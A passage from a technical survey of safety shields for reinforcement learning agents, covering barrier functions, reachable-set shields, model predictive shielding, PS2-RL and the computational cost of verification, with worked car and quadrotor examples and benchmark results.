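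Those limits are also the main reason the constraints can leave no allowed action. Suppose the designer had chosen h = 32d − v², which would be right for brakes that deliver 16 m/s². On the boundary of that set, the condition requires a ≤ −16, which the car cannot achieve. With h = 16d − v², full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the set, because the designer built the braking limit into h. Some methods derive h from simulated runs of a backup policy instead of having the designer write it by hand.

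### Safety layers learned from data

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal et al., 2018) replaces the known dynamics with a learned approximation. The designer chooses a safety signal, such as the distance to an obstacle, and sets a limit for it. A neural network learns from recorded transitions how each control changes the signal over one step. Its prediction is linear in the action, so a final layer on the policy can correct the action with the closed-form formula, without a solver. The formula assumes that at most one constraint requires a correction at a time.

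This approach needs data instead of equations, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the prediction is. For example, if the shield linearises the car's exact condition, 0.25a² + 22a + 80 ≤ 0, by dropping the squared term, it permits any acceleration up to −3.64 m/s². Braking at 3.64 m/s² leaves the car 0.2 metres less than it needs to stop. Krasowski and colleagues therefore place the method among those with probabilistic guarantees.

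The closed formula returns an answer whenever n is not zero, even if the controls cannot carry it out, such as braking at 12 m/s². The layer also looks only one step ahead, so the designer must choose a signal and a limit that leave enough room to stop.

### Reachable sets and zonotopes

A shield can also plan ahead using model predictive control, in which a solver searches for a sequence of actions that keeps every predicted state safe and ends in a set known to be invariant. To project a proposed action, the solver chooses the sequence whose first action is closest to it. If no such sequence exists, the shield continues with the last one it found. This method needs the equations of motion and a safe final set, but not a barrier function that covers the whole operating range. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, its weakness is that designers usually cannot include noise and measurement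 errors directly in the optimisation problem for nonlinear systems.

Their own method handles noise by computing with sets of states. It starts from zonotopes, which are sets of the form

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre, and the vectors gᵢ, called generators, give the directions in which the set extends. The car's possible accelerations form a zonotope in one dimension, a = −2 + 6α. Half a second later, the possible pairs of distance and speed are (20.25, 19) + α(−0.75, 3). The same α appears in both expressions, so the shield can work out directly which accelerations lead to which states.

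Suppose a gust may also change the car's final speed by up to 0.1 m/s. This adds a term β(0, 0.1), with β between −1 and 1. The agent chooses α, but the inequality must hold for every β. The limit on the acceleration then tightens from −3.80 to −3.98. (The safe set itself would also have to shrink to allow for later gusts.)

In most robots, the action affects the state nonlinearly. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore use polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the factors, such as α₁α₂, and can represent curved and non-convex sets. The shield works in three steps:

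1. It computes an over-approximation of all states that the system could reach within a planning horizon under any permitted action.
2. It finds where this set overlaps with an obstacle, and turns each overlap into constraints on the factors that represent the action.
3. It projects the proposal onto the actions that satisfy all the constraints.

To avoid an obstacle with flat faces, the robot must stay on the outer side of at least one face. The optimisation problem represents the choice of face with variables that can only be 0 or 1, which makes it a mixed-integer program. Such programs can be hard to solve in the worst case. Simplifying the polynomial constraints to linear ones makes the program faster to solve but rules out some safe actions.

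The designer must know the equations of motion, bounds on the noise and measurement errors, and every position that moving obstacles might occupy. Even if a safe action exists, the shield may not find it, because it over-approximates the reachable states and considers only plans of a certain form, such as two constant actions in sequence. The guarantee also ends at the planning horizon unless a fail-safe planner can take over or every plan must end in a safe stop.

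Kochdumper and colleagues tested the shield on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with an agent they had trained without it. The unshielded agent reached its goal in 95.35% of the scenarios and collided in 10. With the shield, it reached its goal in 96.25% and had no collisions. The optimisation took 0.043 seconds on average, and the shield planned 0.8 seconds ahead. The guarantee assumes that other drivers obey the traffic rules that the prediction tool uses to bound their movements.

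They also tested the shield on a physical model racing car about half a metre long. In the run they show, the car crashed into an obstacle without the shield and avoided it with the shield. They had measured the car's behaviour beforehand to bound the noise. Solving the optimisation problem on the car's own processor took 0.14 seconds on average.

One experiment compared the shield with reward penalties on a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden region, so safety conflicted with the task. The agent trained with the shield converged after 400,000 steps and never violated a constraint. An agent penalized for violations needed 2 million steps and still entered the forbidden region after training. The set of safe actions was convex, which removed the need for the 0-or-1 variables, and each projection took only 0.004 seconds.

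### How corrections affect learning

The learning algorithm can store the reward of a corrected step with either the proposed or the executed action, and Krasowski and colleagues also tested storing both. If the policy proposes +4 and the car brakes at 3.80 m/s², storing −3.80 records what happened. However, this does not suit algorithms such as PPO, which are designed for data from the current policy, because that policy might almost never choose −3.80. TD3 and SAC, two common algorithms for continuous actions, can learn from actions that another policy chose.

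Storing the proposal causes a different problem. Many algorithms train two networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts the return of an action in a given state. Training shifts the actor's action in the direction that increases the critic's prediction. In the example state, every proposal from −3.80 to +4 leads to the same braking and the same return. An accurate critic therefore predicts the same return across this range, so its slope is zero and gives the actor no direction for improvement. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

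The designer can instead make the projection the last layer of the policy network, so that the critic evaluates only executed actions. The algorithm then has to differentiate through the projection. When one linear constraint is active, the formula from the start of this section gives

∂u′/∂u = I − nnᵀ/‖n‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a gradient by this matrix removes the part that points along n and keeps the rest. If the constraint limits only the car's acceleration, the policy can still learn to steer but gets no signal about how hard to brake. If two different constraints are active at once, a policy with two controls gets no signal at all.

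Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same whether the projection is part of the environment or part of the policy. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, including the standard form of advantage actor-critic, the individual updates are also identical. The choice matters for algorithms with deterministic policies, because a projection inside the policy always removes part of the gradient, whereas a projection in the environment does so only to the extent that the critic is accurate. An inaccurate critic can have a slope where the true return is flat, which may help the actor change its actions.

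A common remedy is to subtract w‖u − u′‖² from the reward, where w sets the strength of the penalty. For the car, the penalty is about 60.8w for proposing +4 and 14.4w for proposing 0, so moving towards braking again increases the reward. The penalty also changes the agent's objective, since the agent may give up some of the original reward to avoid later corrections.

If the projection is inside the policy, designers usually add the size of the current correction to the training loss. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that also predicts future corrections. In their experiments, action aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies, projecting inside the policy matched or outperformed penalised projection in the environment across a range of tasks.

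Without a remedy, a policy can come to depend on its shield. Nothing trains the car's policy to stop proposing +4 as long as the shield turns it into −3.80, and without the shield the car would accelerate into the wall. In Kochdumper and colleagues' tests in obstacle-filled tunnels, the shield still changed a trained quadrotor agent's action in 5,078 of 5,760 steps. An older shield that searched for safe actions by random sampling intervened equally often and made slightly larger corrections, averaging 1.22 m/s compared with 1.13 m/s.

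Adding the shield only after training also carries a risk. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy trained without a shield may rely on unsafe states, and may perform worse or fail once a shield blocks them because it has never learned an alternative. This did not happen in the traffic experiment, where the agent reached its goal slightly more often after the shield was added. In the quadrotor task with the forbidden region, the agent was safe whether the shield was added before or after training, but it flew more smoothly when it had trained with the shield.

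Walter and colleagues study agents that learn in differentiable simulators, which can compute exactly how the reward changes with the action. If the shield removes any of this gradient, the agent cannot learn from it. An alternative to projection is to compress the whole range of actions into the safe range. For the car, this would map +4 to −3.8, 0 to −5.2 and −4 to −6.6. Different proposals still lead to different actions, which preserves the gradient, but the shield also changes −4, which was already safe. Walter and colleagues adapted both projection and a more general form of this compression. On three control tasks, their shielded agents needed no more experience than unshielded ones and performed at least as well.

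### Masking, replacement and projection compared

In the quadrotor benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, replacement did best on average, but the results varied with the learning algorithm. The quadrotor moved in a vertical plane under random disturbances and had two controls. All the shields used the same invariant safe set, so the safety model did not cause the differences in performance. TD3 and SAC used continuous actions, deep Q-learning (DQN) used discrete ones, and PPO was tested with both.

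A second task, balancing a pendulum, showed few clear differences between the shields. The table gives the quadrotor's average reward in 30 test episodes after training, where rewards closer to zero are better. The percentages in brackets are the share of steps in which the shield changed the action. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action, and only the last column includes a penalty for corrections.

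| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Projection with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) |

Replacement earned more than unpenalised projection with every algorithm except continuous PPO, and it intervened less often with all five. The penalty had its largest effect with discrete PPO, cutting corrections from 46% of steps to 2%. The choice of learning algorithm affected the reward at least as much as the form of the shield. Masking earned −0.16 with TD3, better than replacement or projection, but −0.43 with continuous PPO, worse than both. Its continuous version compressed the action range and required the safe actions to form a box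 with the same centre as the full range, which limits its use.

With projection, storing the executed action lowered continuous PPO's reward from −0.31 to −0.44 but raised TD3's from −0.25 to −0.21, as one would expect from how these algorithms learn.

Without a shield, the TD3, SAC and continuous PPO agents had violation rates of 94% to 96% in the test episodes. The unshielded discrete PPO agent had no violations and earned a reward of −0.11, slightly more than the same algorithm earned with any of the unpenalised shields in the table. A shield can therefore reduce reward slightly when the agent would have learned safe behaviour anyway, although nobody could have relied on the agent learning it.

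Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. They cite its higher intervention rate, its complexity and optimisation problems that turn out to be infeasible. Other comparisons in their survey are inconclusive. In a driving task, Wang (2022) found that projection reached the goal more often than masking, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that masking converged slightly faster than projection in adaptive cruise control.

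The benchmark may also understate what projection can achieve, because it applied the same penalty to every correction. According to Markgraf and colleagues, earlier work found that penalties proportional to the size of the correction often led to better agents than constant penalties or none. Bejarano and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on a real quadrotor.

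## Checking an action by simulating a backup policy

The shields described so far need either a table covering every state or a formula for the safe actions. A designer can avoid both by supplying a backup policy, such as full braking, and a small set of states in which the agent can certainly stay safe. The shield then simulates taking the proposed action once and switching to the backup policy afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced this method, known as MPS.

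### One step of the policy, then the backup

At every decision, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the known safe set without a violation, the shield accepts the proposed action. Otherwise the agent takes the backup policy's action.

For the car, the backup policy is full braking, and the known safe set contains every state in which the car stands still. The car is again 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. The proposed acceleration of +4 would leave it 19.5 metres from the wall, but it would then need 30.25 metres to stop. In the simulation, the car is 9.5 metres from the wall after half a second of braking and 1.5 metres away after one second, and then it hits the wall, so the shield rejects +4. An acceleration of −4 would leave the car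 20.5 metres from the wall, and it would need 20.25 metres to stop. The simulated car comes to rest 0.25 metres from the wall, so the shield accepts −4.

A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, reaches the known safe set within N steps without a violation. The safety proof uses induction to show that if the current state is recoverable, the next one is too. If the shield accepts the proposed action, it has just checked that the next state is recoverable. If the shield rejects the action, the agent takes one step along a backup run that leads to the known safe set. The rest of that run still leads there, so the next state is recoverable. Since no recoverable state is unsafe, an agent that starts in one stays safe for as long as the shield runs.

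The recoverable states thus form an invariant safe set, but nobody has to compute it. The grid for the car had 32,000 cells for just two state variables, whereas the simulation tests only the state that the car is about to enter. The computation needed for each decision grows in proportion to N. If the computer runs out of time, the shield can reject the action without losing the guarantee, because the backup policy is still available.

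Bastani designed the method for robots in unfamiliar surroundings. Verifying safety in advance for every arrangement of obstacles would require adding the obstacles' positions to the state, which quickly makes the computation infeasible. A simulation can instead take the positions from the sensors at runtime, provided that the sensors are accurate. The shield still needs a description of which states are safe, a requirement that *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) attributes to MPS and its later extensions.

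The car does not have to stop completely after the shield rejects an action. After half a second of full braking, the car is 21 metres from the wall at 16 m/s, and the shield would again accept an action of −4.

### Building the backup policy

A car can use braking as its backup policy, but a walking robot that stops moving its legs falls over. Bastani's backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy brings the robot to a safe resting point, such as standing upright, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. Without the recovery policy, only the resting points would be recoverable, so the robot could never move.

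The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It needs no separate proof, because the shield simulates it before allowing any action that would make the robot depend on it. If the network fails to bring the robot to rest in simulation, the shield rejects the action.

The equilibrium policy needs a proof of safety because the robot may have to rely on it indefinitely. For resting points where a small push would topple the robot, Bastani uses a linear feedback controller and computes a region around the point from which the controller provably keeps the robot safe. The proof assumes polynomial equations of motion. For other systems, he uses polynomial approximations, which he considers accurate enough in practice, but the formal guarantee no longer holds.

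### A weak backup makes a cautious shield

A poor backup policy makes the shield too strict. If the car's backup brakes at only 4 m/s², only states in the smaller invariant set v² ≤ 8d count as recoverable. The car at 30 metres and 20 m/s is outside that set, even though full braking would save it. A short simulation can also make the shield too strict. Full braking slows the car by at most 16 m/s in two seconds, so a shield that simulates only two seconds rejects every action that leaves the car moving faster than 16 m/s, even on an empty road.

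Even with a strong backup policy, the shield can block actions that would have turned out safe, because it checks what would happen if the agent took one learned action and then switched to the backup. Suppose the road crosses a railway line, and stopping on the tracks counts as unsafe. The car can still stop before the line, but if it drove on for half a second and then braked, it would stop on the tracks. MPS makes it brake now, even if the learned policy would have taken it across safely.

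*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares MPS with gatekeeper, which tests several possible times for the backup to take over. At the railway line, gatekeeper finds that the car can follow its policy for two more seconds and brake on the far side. MPS is the special case in which the shield tests only one switching time, the end of the next step. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the learned policy act in every state where MPS does, and possibly in others. However, gatekeeper has to simulate more runs and predict the learned policy's behaviour further ahead.

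### Random disturbances

The induction assumes that the real system does exactly what the simulation predicts. With random disturbances, a single simulation shows only one of many possible outcomes. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, therefore simulate the backup policy many times, drawing disturbances from a known distribution.

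One backup policy plans a path to a resting point and then uses model predictive control to follow it. For each time step, the shield fits a box around the simulated deviations from the path. The shield accepts an action only if the path, widened by these boxes, avoids every unsafe state and ends inside an invariant set around the resting point.

Statistical learning theory gives the number of simulations needed. For n state variables, let M be a number of runs that satisfies

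M ≥ (n ln(2eM/n) + ln(4/δ)) / ε².

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the box for one time step misses at most a fraction ε of the possible outcomes. To cover a backup run of T steps, both ε and δ are multiplied by T + 1. With four state variables, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires about 630,000 runs.

Li and Bastani used 1,500 runs in their experiments, for which the formula guarantees only an ε of about 0.16 per time step. They argue that the true risk is lower because the boxes are larger than necessary. To save time, they computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and estimated the final invariant set from samples. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee and that the method is still too slow for production systems. Even without the shortcuts, the guarantee would not cover an unlimited run, because a large enough disturbance can occur at any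 step.

The experiments used a cart balancing a pole and two kinds of particle moving among obstacles, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds for each. The learned policy alone was often unsafe, and ordinary MPS, which ignores the disturbances, did only slightly better. The robust version was safe in every run, but 150 safe runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%. Performance dropped most for the particle that had to steer like a car, whose probability of reaching its goal fell by about 20%.

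### Planning a better recovery

A backup policy that only stops the agent can also hinder its task. An agent that halts in front of an obstacle is safe, but it may never learn to go around it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) measures the resulting loss of return as recovery regret. In each state s where the backup takes over, the loss is the best achievable return, V\*(s), minus the return from taking the backup's action once and acting optimally afterwards, Q\*(s, π_backup(s)). Recovery regret is the expected loss, counted as zero wherever the learned policy keeps control.

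Their method, dynamic MPS, checks proposals in the same way but plans a replacement when it rejects one. The planner searches for n + 1 actions, a₀ to aₙ, that maximise

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

subject to every state along the way being recoverable. Q is the learning agent's own estimate of future return, which lets the planner take account of rewards beyond its short horizon. If it finds no plan, the agent uses the ordinary backup. When the shield rejects +4 for the car, MPS brakes at 8 m/s², whereas a planner that values speed could choose −4, which is also safe.

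The agent learns from these planned recoveries and receives a large penalty for each rejected proposal. Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret falls exponentially as the planning horizon grows. However, planning also takes exponentially more computation. The car's four accelerations give 16 possible sequences of two actions and over a million sequences of ten. In practice, they found that a fairly short horizon was enough.

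On 13 benchmarks with deterministic dynamics, dynamic MPS invoked the shield 76% less often than MPS and earned 29% higher returns after training. The other baselines were TD3, two algorithms with cost constraints, and REVEL, which updates a symbolic backup policy during training.

### Turning the simulation into limits on the action

MPS either accepts an action or discards it. A backup control barrier function uses the same simulation to calculate limits on the action, so the shield can replace a proposed action that exceeds them with the nearest permitted one. At each moment of the simulated backup run, the system has some margin before it violates a constraint. The shield limits how fast the current action may shrink each margin.

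Take the car's distance from the wall as the margin. If the car brakes fully from 30 metres and 20 m/s, it will be d(τ) = 30 − 20τ + 4τ² metres from the wall after τ seconds, until it stops after 2.5 seconds. Choosing an acceleration a instead of −8 for a brief moment Δt makes the car (a + 8)Δt faster, so τ seconds later it is τ(a + 8)Δt closer to the wall. The margin at τ therefore shrinks at the rate τ(a + 8). As with an ordinary barrier function, this rate may be at most κ times the margin, which gives

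a ≤ κ · d(τ)/τ − 8.

With κ = 2 per second, the prediction for one second ahead limits acceleration to +20 m/s², more than the car can deliver. The limit is −2 m/s² for two seconds ahead and −4 m/s² for the moment the car stops. The strictest limit applies, so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. The hand-written barrier function h = 16d − v² gave the same answer, but here the designer only had to supply the braking policy and the equations of motion.

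For more complicated systems, the shield calculates how each simulated future state depends on the current one. With control-affine dynamics, the projection is again a quadratic program. The backup's action always satisfies the limits (for the car, a = −8 does not shrink any margin), so the program has a solution in every recoverable state. With a hand-written barrier function, the program may have no solution if the designer overlooked a limit on the controls.

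Looking ahead also helps when a control affects safety only indirectly. For example, rotating a quadrotor changes its height only after the tilt has redirected its thrust. A simple limit on the current rate of climb therefore has no term for the rotation, but the simulated future heights depend on it.

### PS2-RL: learning the backup, then the task

The remaining difficulty is finding a backup policy that can recover from many states. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, which trains a backup policy with reinforcement learning and uses it to shield a second policy that learns the task.

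The designer first certifies a small base set around an equilibrium, such as a quadrotor hovering at a height of 2 metres. A linear controller keeps the system inside this set. The proof uses a function V(e) = eᵀPe, where e is the deviation from the equilibrium and the matrix P comes from the linearised dynamics. Close enough to the equilibrium, the controller makes V fall even under the true nonlinear dynamics, so a sufficiently small ellipsoid V ≤ c is invariant. The ellipsoid must also lie within the safety limits and be small enough that the controller never exceeds the actuators' limits. Yun and colleagues report checking these two conditions for the ellipsoids they used. For invariance, they cite a theorem that applies to ellipsoids below a certain size.

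In the first phase of training, a recovery policy learns to reach the base set. It receives βᵏ if it arrives safely after k steps and 0 if it fails, where β is slightly below 1. With β = 0.92, as in one of the paper's tasks, arriving after 10 steps is worth 0.43 and arriving after 20 steps is worth 0.19, so the policy learns to return quickly. Speed matters because the shield simulates only one or two seconds ahead. As in MPS, the recovery policy needs no certificate, and a badly trained one makes the shield more restrictive but not unsafe.

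In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed and a task policy learns with the soft actor-critic algorithm (SAC). The last layer of the task policy's network projects each action onto the set that the backup barrier constraints permit. This layer solves a differentiable quadratic program, so the task policy learns from the effects of its corrected actions. Yun and colleagues prove that the corrected actions are safe whatever the network's weights, so safety does not depend on whether training succeeds. They also prove that the network with this layer can still approximate any continuous policy that satisfies the constraints. The result is optimal only among the policies that this backup can certify, and a safe policy outside that class may achieve a higher reward.

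### Tests on a unicycle and a quadrotor

Both test tasks required the agent to follow a path that left the safe set, so no safe policy could track it perfectly. The unicycle, a simple vehicle model with three state variables, had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a wave that swung 2.5 metres to each side. The quadrotor, with ten state variables, had to stay under a 3-metre ceiling while flying a vertical loop that included a full flip and peaked at 3.5 metres.

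Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes. The table shows the root-mean-square tracking error, averaged over the middle half of the seeds, and the share of all 10,000 episodes that had no violation. The first four methods have no shield. CBF-RL uses an explicit barrier function, and the two versions of PS2-RL differ only in the recovery policy.

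| Method | Unicycle: sideways error | Unicycle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, small penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, large penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
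| MPS | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed recovery | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned recovery | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

PS2-RL with learned recovery had the smallest of these errors among the methods that were safe in every episode. On the unicycle task, a vehicle that stays in its lane cannot have a sideways error below about 0.35 metres, because the path it is meant to follow leaves the lane. PS2-RL's error of 0.53 metres is about 0.18 metres above that limit. PS2-RL followed the target speed less closely than MPS, with an error of 0.80 m/s against 0.48 m/s, but the reward gave much more weight to sideways position.

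The learned recovery policy accounts for much of the improvement. On a grid of about 4.9 million unicycle states, it could recover within one second from 33% of the states outside the base set, compared with 23% for the hand-designed policy. A separate policy trained for a three-second horizon covered 98% of the largest invariant safe set on the slice of states the researchers checked. For the quadrotor, a grid over ten variables would have been too large to check, so they sampled states near the intended path. The learned policy recovered from 84% of these states and the hand-designed one from 60%. Just below the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%.

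The failures of MPS on the unicycle task are surprising because Bastani's theorem rules them out under its assumptions. Yun and colleagues suspect that rapid switching between the learned policy and the backup caused them. The starting states may also have contributed. The researchers tested every method from the same states, which they had selected so that PS2-RL's backup could recover from them. They do not report checking whether the recovery policy used by MPS could also do so.

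Some baselines were also at a disadvantage. The task policy in MPS trained without a shield, although its recovery policy had more time to reach the base set than the one in PS2-RL. The barrier function in CBF-RL could correct the quadrotor's thrust but not its rotation. The comparison also omitted Dynamic MPS, which was designed so that recovery interferes less with the task.

### Computing time and the role of the projection layer

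On a single NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, training the recovery policy took 14 minutes for the unicycle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor. Training the task policy took 4.35 hours for the unicycle and 12.75 hours for the quadrotor. Each decision then took 0.34 milliseconds for the unicycle and 0.62 milliseconds for the quadrotor, including the backup simulation and the quadratic program. The shield was easily fast enough, since the unicycle made a decision every 50 milliseconds and the quadrotor every 20 milliseconds.

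Yun and colleagues also added a wall on each side of the quadrotor. This raised the number of inequalities in the quadratic program from 110 to 312, but training took only 12.8% longer, and each decision took 0.82 milliseconds, 31.9% longer than before. All 10,000 test episodes were safe. The computation needed to solve the quadratic program grows linearly with the number of inequalities, and the computation needed to find how the simulated states depend on the current state grows at most with the cube of the number of state variables.

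Two further tests used the quadrotor policy with the best tracking among the ten seeds. When the researchers removed the projection layer after training, the quadrotor rose above the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 0.49 metres at the highest point of each episode. The network had learned to fly well with the layer's corrections but not to stay below the ceiling without them.

In the other test, Yun and colleagues added the layer to a policy that had trained without it. Every episode was safe, but tracking errors were 69 to 82% larger than when the policy trained through the layer. They describe the late addition as "41-45% worse", which understates the difference, because 41 to 45% is how much smaller the errors were with training through the layer. Both tests concern a single selected policy, so the size of the effect for a typical policy is uncertain.

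### What the guarantee assumes

The proof for PS2-RL requires known, deterministic, control-affine dynamics. Yun and colleagues suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace the explicit equations, but the constraints would then be local approximations, and the shield would need extra safety margins. The designer must also certify the base set in advance, and the agent must start in a state from which the backup policy can reach that set within the simulated time.

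The proof also assumes that the constraints hold at every moment of the simulated backup run, but the software checks only finitely many moments. In the car example, checking only the predictions for one and two seconds ahead would permit an acceleration of −2, and half a second later the car could no longer stop in time. The agent also holds each action until its next decision, so it must make decisions often enough to stay safe in between. Under standard smoothness conditions, sufficiently closely spaced checks and sufficiently frequent decisions solve both problems.

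The 100% safety rates come from simulations that used the same equations of motion as the shield, so they are evidence that the software works as intended when those equations are exact. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested PS2-RL on hardware, where wind, delays and measurement errors would make the real backup run differ from the simulated one.

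## Why verification costs grow so fast

The PS2-RL shield checked an action for a quadrotor with ten state variables in less than a millisecond, although a grid over those variables would have been too large to check. The amount of computation a guarantee requires depends on what the designer wants to prove and when the computation happens.

### Before deployment, during training and at runtime

Synthesis means computing the shield before the agent starts, for example as a table of safe actions. The designer does this once and can leave a large computer running for days. At runtime, the shield must finish each check before the next decision, often on the robot's processor. Doing more of the computation in advance usually leaves less to do at runtime.

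Training adds more verification work if the designer wants to prove that the network itself is safe. Anderson (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, points out that a reinforcement learning agent uses its network to gather data during training, so every version that acts in the environment has to be safe. In ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, CORA took 33 seconds to verify one network flying a simulated quadrotor, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). If training changed the network 10,000 times and each version needed its own proof that took this long, verification would take almost four days with CORA and more than a year with CROWN-Reach.

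A shield that treats the policy as a black box avoids this repetition. Methods that also update a symbolic policy during training, such as REVEL, must verify each new version, though a symbolic policy is easier to verify than a neural network. Both approaches still require computation for synthesis, and Anderson writes that his own verified shields are difficult to apply to complex environments.

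### State explosion

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of its graph. The graph contains a state for every combination of the variables' values, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state explosion. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states, and each additional one doubles that number.

The car's grid has cells of 0.5 metres by 0.25 m/s, so covering distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s takes 200 × 120 = 24,000 cells. If the shield must also track a second car in the same way, it needs a cell for every combination of the two cars' cells, which makes 24,000² = 576 million. A third car brings the total to about 1.4 × 10¹³. Recording which of four accelerations are safe takes four bits per cell, so the table occupies 12 kilobytes for one car, 288 megabytes for two and almost 7 terabytes for three.

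The number of transitions per cell grows too. An action usually moves the states in a cell to a region that overlaps two cells along each axis, which makes four cells in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. The algorithm must check all of them.

Yun and colleagues checked the unicycle on a grid over three state variables, with 201 × 121 × 201 points, or 4.9 million. A grid of the same density in ten dimensions would have about 2 × 10²² points. A computer that processed a billion points per second would need more than 600,000 years to process them all.

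Refining a grid also takes more computation in higher dimensions. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) computes safe sets for continuous states on a grid of points, and allows for an error that grows with the distance between neighbouring points. Halving that distance halves the error allowance but multiplies the number of points by 2ⁿ for n state variables, so a grid with six variables needs 64 times as many points.

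When a finite safety game is described variable by variable, deciding whether the agent can win is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm that solves all such games needs exponential time for some of them. A particular game may be much easier. For instance, if two cars can never affect each other, a designer can compute two tables of 24,000 cells each instead of one with 576 million.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

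Control engineers use a version of the safety game for systems that move continuously. A function l(x) gives the margin of safety in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative in unsafe states. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin that occurs between time t and a final time T when the controller tries to maximize that margin and the disturbance tries to minimize it. The agent can stay safe from time t until T exactly when it starts in a state where V(x, t) is at least zero.

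This function satisfies a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

∂V/∂t + min(0, max over a, min over w of ∇V · f(x, a, w)) = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Here a is the action, w the disturbance and f the rate at which the state changes. The inner expression is the rate at which V changes along the system's path when both sides play optimally. Taking the minimum with zero ensures that moving away later cannot raise the value of a run that has already come too close to an obstacle. A solver starts from the known values at time T and works backwards in small steps, much as the algorithm for finite games marks dangerous states by working backwards from the unsafe ones.

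At each step, the solver estimates the gradient ∇V from the differences between neighbouring grid points, so it needs the values over the whole grid. With only 30 points per variable and four bytes per value, a grid takes 2.9 gigabytes for six variables, 87 gigabytes for seven and 2.6 terabytes for eight. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly six state variables on standard hardware. For control-affine systems, the optimal action always lies at a limit of the controls, so the resulting controller may switch rapidly between extremes, and engineers usually have to smooth it before using it on hardware.

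A neural network can learn V from sampled states instead of storing it on a grid, so its memory use need not grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. But a learned function is an approximation, and beyond about six dimensions there is usually no exact solution to compare it with.

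Simulated runs can at least show how often such a function is wrong. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tested several learned functions on a ten-dimensional quadrotor among spherical obstacles. In three settings, between 0.004% and 0.16% of runs from states that its own method classed as safe ended in a collision. For DeepReach, an established neural solver trained separately for each scene, the rate was between 0.10% and 13.2%. The new method was also more cautious, recognising only 79% of the reference safe set among dense obstacles. A collision rate of 0.004% may be good enough for some purposes, but it doesn't guarantee safety in the worst case.

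### Rules with memory, hidden states and other agents

The safety rule can also enlarge the game. Suppose the car must brake exactly ten steps after any step in which a warning light is on. The automaton for this rule has to record in which of the last ten steps the light was on, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Combined with the car's 24,000 cells, this makes almost 25 million states. If the car only has to brake at some point within ten steps of a warning, the automaton needs just 11 states, because it can count down from the oldest warning since the car last braked. (Each automaton also has one state for violations.) In the worst case, a formula in linear temporal logic needs an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

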